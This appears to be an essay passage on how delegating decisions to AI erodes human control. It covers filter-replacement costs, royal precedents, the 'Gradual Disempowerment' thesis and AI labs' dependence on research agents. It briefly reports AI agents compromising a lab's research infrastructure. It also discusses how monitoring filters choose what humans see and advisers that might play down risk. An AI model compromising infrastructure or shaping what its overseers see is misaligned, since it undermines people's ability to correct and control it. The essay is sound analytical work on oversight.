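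Replacing a filter is more worthwhile for the decision-maker than reversing single decisions, because she pays once and avoids a loss every year. If a filter loses her 3 a year and she would otherwise keep it for two more years, she should replace it with one that costs 5, because keeping it would lose her 6. But if the 5 has to come out of this year's budget, she may put off the replacement, and next year she will have the same reason to wait.

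### What makes the cost rise

The principal in the table knows what she is losing. The grants official usually doesn't, and finding out costs something too. Suppose a new filter costs 5, a review of the rejected files costs 1, and a bad filter would lose the official 8. If she thinks there is an even chance that her current filter is bad, she should order the review, which costs 3.5 on average, including a new filter if she needs one, while doing nothing costs 4. If she puts the chance at one in five, the review costs 2 on average and doing nothing costs 1.6, so she sensibly does nothing. But she then has a one in five chance of losing 8 without ever finding out. Her estimate also comes partly from the shortlists she has seen, and a bad filter can produce a respectable shortlist.

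Taking control back may also require rebuilding skills. If the staff who used to read applications have left, the agency has to hire and train new readers before it can stop using the software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that skills can start to decline even before software takes over a task, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect a machine to have it. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how quickly an office would lose the ability to read grant applications.

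Suppose going back to human readers costs 5 in the first year, and the cost rises by 1 a year. If the official expects the filter to lose her 8 over its remaining life, she should replace it in the first year. By the fifth year, going back costs 9 and she should put up with the loss, even though her legal powers haven't changed. Having people read a sample of the rejected files each year would slow the rise by keeping a few readers in practice.

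A vendor can deliberately raise the cost of regaining authority. Aghion and Tirole mention that this cost may be a payment to somebody, such as a "golden parachute" for departing managers. A termination fee in a software contract is similar. If the vendor expects its filter to lose the agency 8, it has a reason to ask for a fee of 9. The agency can resist such a fee most easily before it signs, while it still has other bidders.

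Speed also matters, because a faster program makes more errors before anyone can respond. A program that makes one mistake in every 100 cases will make about one mistake in ten weeks if it handles 10 cases a week, and about 1,000 if it handles 10,000 a week. The official can switch off both programs equally quickly, but with the faster one she also has about 1,000 people to find and compensate.

### Kings and their ministers

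David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a historical comparison in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He asked how kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power, became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre.

George III and William IV both used the king's formal right to dismiss a government, but only George III was able to keep the replacement in office. In December 1783, he dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons and appointed William Pitt, who won a general election the following spring. In November 1834, William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, and Robert Peel became prime minister. Peel's party gained seats in the next election but did not win a majority. The Commons defeated him repeatedly, he resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back. No British monarch has dismissed a government since.

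William could still legally choose his ministers, but the ministers he wanted could no longer govern. One likely reason is the Reform Act of 1832, which had abolished many of the small boroughs where a rich patron could decide an election. Comparing two elections can't isolate the Act's effect, since Pitt may have been more popular than Peel.

The cases support the general point that somebody can keep a formal right but find that using it would do them too much harm. They are a poorer guide to software, because a scoring program has no backing of its own, whereas Melbourne had a party, voters and a majority that could refuse to pass the king's measures. The main obstacle to dropping a program is that other people have come to rely on it. The vendor may sue and the official's colleagues may complain about the extra reading, but no parliament will force her to take it back.

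The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the monarch still had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. So a monarch could know all about a decision and be unable to change it, whereas the grants official can change any decision she knows about but doesn't know about most of them.

Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, may be closer to the case of software. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see the new industries growing, but as Duvenaud understands it, they mostly missed out on the new wealth, even though nobody took their land. Similarly, the grants official could keep complete control of her 20 grants and still lose influence if the agency put most of its new money into a programme run by software.

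### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this worry from one office to a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by AI systems or by people who misuse them.

They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they served people too badly. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because a strike has little effect when nobody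 needs the strikers' work.

The losses then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may grow richer while they lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold and the human share of income fell from 60 to 12 per cent, people's total income would still double. In the absolute version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outcompeted them for these resources.

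Competition can keep a decision-maker from taking control back. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't. Suppose each of two firms loses 5 by relying on a program that serves it badly. A firm that gives up the program alone loses 10 to its rival, but if both give it up, each loses only 2. Neither will give it up first, although both would be better off if they did so together. A decision-maker can therefore have the legal right to take control back, know exactly what she is losing, and still be sensible to leave the program in place.

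The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled for ten years, organisations would have time to train people again and write better contracts. The argument also doesn't specify how quickly any of this would happen, so it is hard to say what evidence from the next few years would count against it.

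### Warnings, owners and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that leaders who had solved the technical problem of making AI do what they want could ask a truthful AI system whether they were losing control. If they were, they would get a clear warning and have every reason to act on it.

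This is a good answer to the problem of not knowing, since the official could have such a system search the rejected files. But it assumes the adviser is truthful. If the vendor that supplied the filter also supplied the adviser, it may have discouraged the adviser from recommending a competitor. The official also has to want the answer. The notes describe a possible future in which most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and they ignore the minority who don't.

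Advice also doesn't lower the cost of acting. If an honest adviser tells the official that keeping her filter will cost her 8 and replacing it will cost 9, she will keep it. The adviser would have to find her a cheaper alternative, such as a contract with another vendor or an agreement with other agencies to switch together. According to the notes, AI is expected to help with this kind of coordination.

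They also argue that owners keep an important means of control. If AI systems do not own property, all the income they generate goes to capital owners, and governments can tax any money the systems do earn. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so the result would be an extreme concentration of power among a few people rather than a loss of power by everyone.

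Even those few would have to rely on their formal rights, as shareholders already do. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy they didn't understand, and that it was unclear whether their property rights would hold in practice. He admitted he had no conclusive explanation of why people wouldn't go on collecting a small share of the income forever.

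Voters can also try to take control back, but Duvenaud expects them to fail. He thinks candidates will promise to keep humans in charge, then find that competition with other countries prevents them from doing it. The events of 1835 give some reason to be more optimistic than his prediction. William's formal right failed because Melbourne's allies had won more seats than Peel's, so the history of the monarchy is partly a history of voters gaining control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments needed those voters as workers and taxpayers, and might not need them in future.

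The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to coordinate. According to the notes, only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their leaders have an obvious interest in not losing everything. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise how many systems would have to resist the same pressure at once. The notes' guess is that a loss of power by all humans, with technical alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Neither number is based on data, and Duvenaud's covers every way that destruction could happen.

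Another question in the notes is whether handing over decisions is a loss. If an AI system pursues people's goals better than they can, they may get more of what they want by letting it decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this is delegation to an agent with a congruence close to 1. The argument for delegating is strong where somebody can check the result, as with forecasts of coffee demand, but much weaker where the system's own summaries are the only evidence that it shares people's goals.

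### AI laboratories

Companies that build AI now use it for much of their own research, so their staff are an early example of people supervising work they could not easily take back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that "people still set our research priorities". According to the company, people also decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

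Events in the summer support part of this. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. The people in charge evidently could still stop the work. They stopped it after a serious loss, as contingent delegation predicts, so the case is little evidence of how they respond to small losses.

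A restriction can also move work elsewhere, as the company's figures show. In August the company imposed tighter security on its Astra model because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased allocations to other models made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. The managers may have wanted this shift, since the other models were under fewer restrictions for a reason. But someone who wanted to slow research as a whole would have achieved very little.

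Going back to research without agents would disrupt OpenAI's work far more than a two-week pause. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. This doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research, because an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. There are small signs that the human alternative to agents is shrinking. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments reported lower attendance, and one stopped holding them. A company can restart office hours in a week, but replacing the people who could answer researchers' questions would take longer if they had left.

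OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. It sorted their output with a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, but token counts are a poor measure of influence. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and then 200 tokens that recommend three experiments to run next, planning is 0.4 per cent of its output, but those 200 tokens may determine what the researcher does for the next month. The agents' analysis of past experiments also isn't counted as planning, although people use it to decide which ideas to pursue.

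Later in September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a different measure and found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives under 1 per cent for February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March. Anthropic used a scale that also comes from Epoch AI, on which a system leads if it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI collaborates under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

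Two tasks could get the same rating for who does the work even if different parties framed the options. In the first task, a researcher lists 30 ideas for making training more efficient, and Claude tests all of them and reports every result. In the second, the researcher asks Claude to make training more efficient, and Claude thinks of 30 ideas, drops 27 after quick tests and presents the other three. Claude leads both tasks and a person makes the final choice, so OpenAI's description of people judging which ideas to pursue would fit both equally well. But in the second task the researcher, like the grants official, is choosing from a shortlist.

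"Supervises" can also mean anything from checking every test to reading a half-page summary. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an overloaded principal checks less. Anthropic's safety monitoring also depends on filters. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, to people. People could hardly read all 100,000, but whether they see the right 50 depends on how the system ranks them.

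Outsiders have to rely on the companies for nearly all of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of AI models can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the laboratories. That is probably true, but relying on internal evidence lets each laboratory choose what to measure and when to publish. Even an honest company's measures can be unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its criticisms included the size of the sample and the framing of the questions. The 26 per cent figure avoids some of these problems because it comes from Slack messages and other work records. But those records are likely to describe the option somebody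 chose in much more detail than the ones an agent discarded.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could take 100 tasks that Claude led, show the researchers the ideas it dropped, and count how often they would have chosen one of those instead. If the researchers preferred a dropped idea in two cases, Claude's filtering would matter little, however much of the work it did. If they did so in 40, "people still set our research priorities" would be true only in a narrow sense. The test would miss any idea that Claude never thought of, and the researchers would need enough time and skill to recognise a good one.
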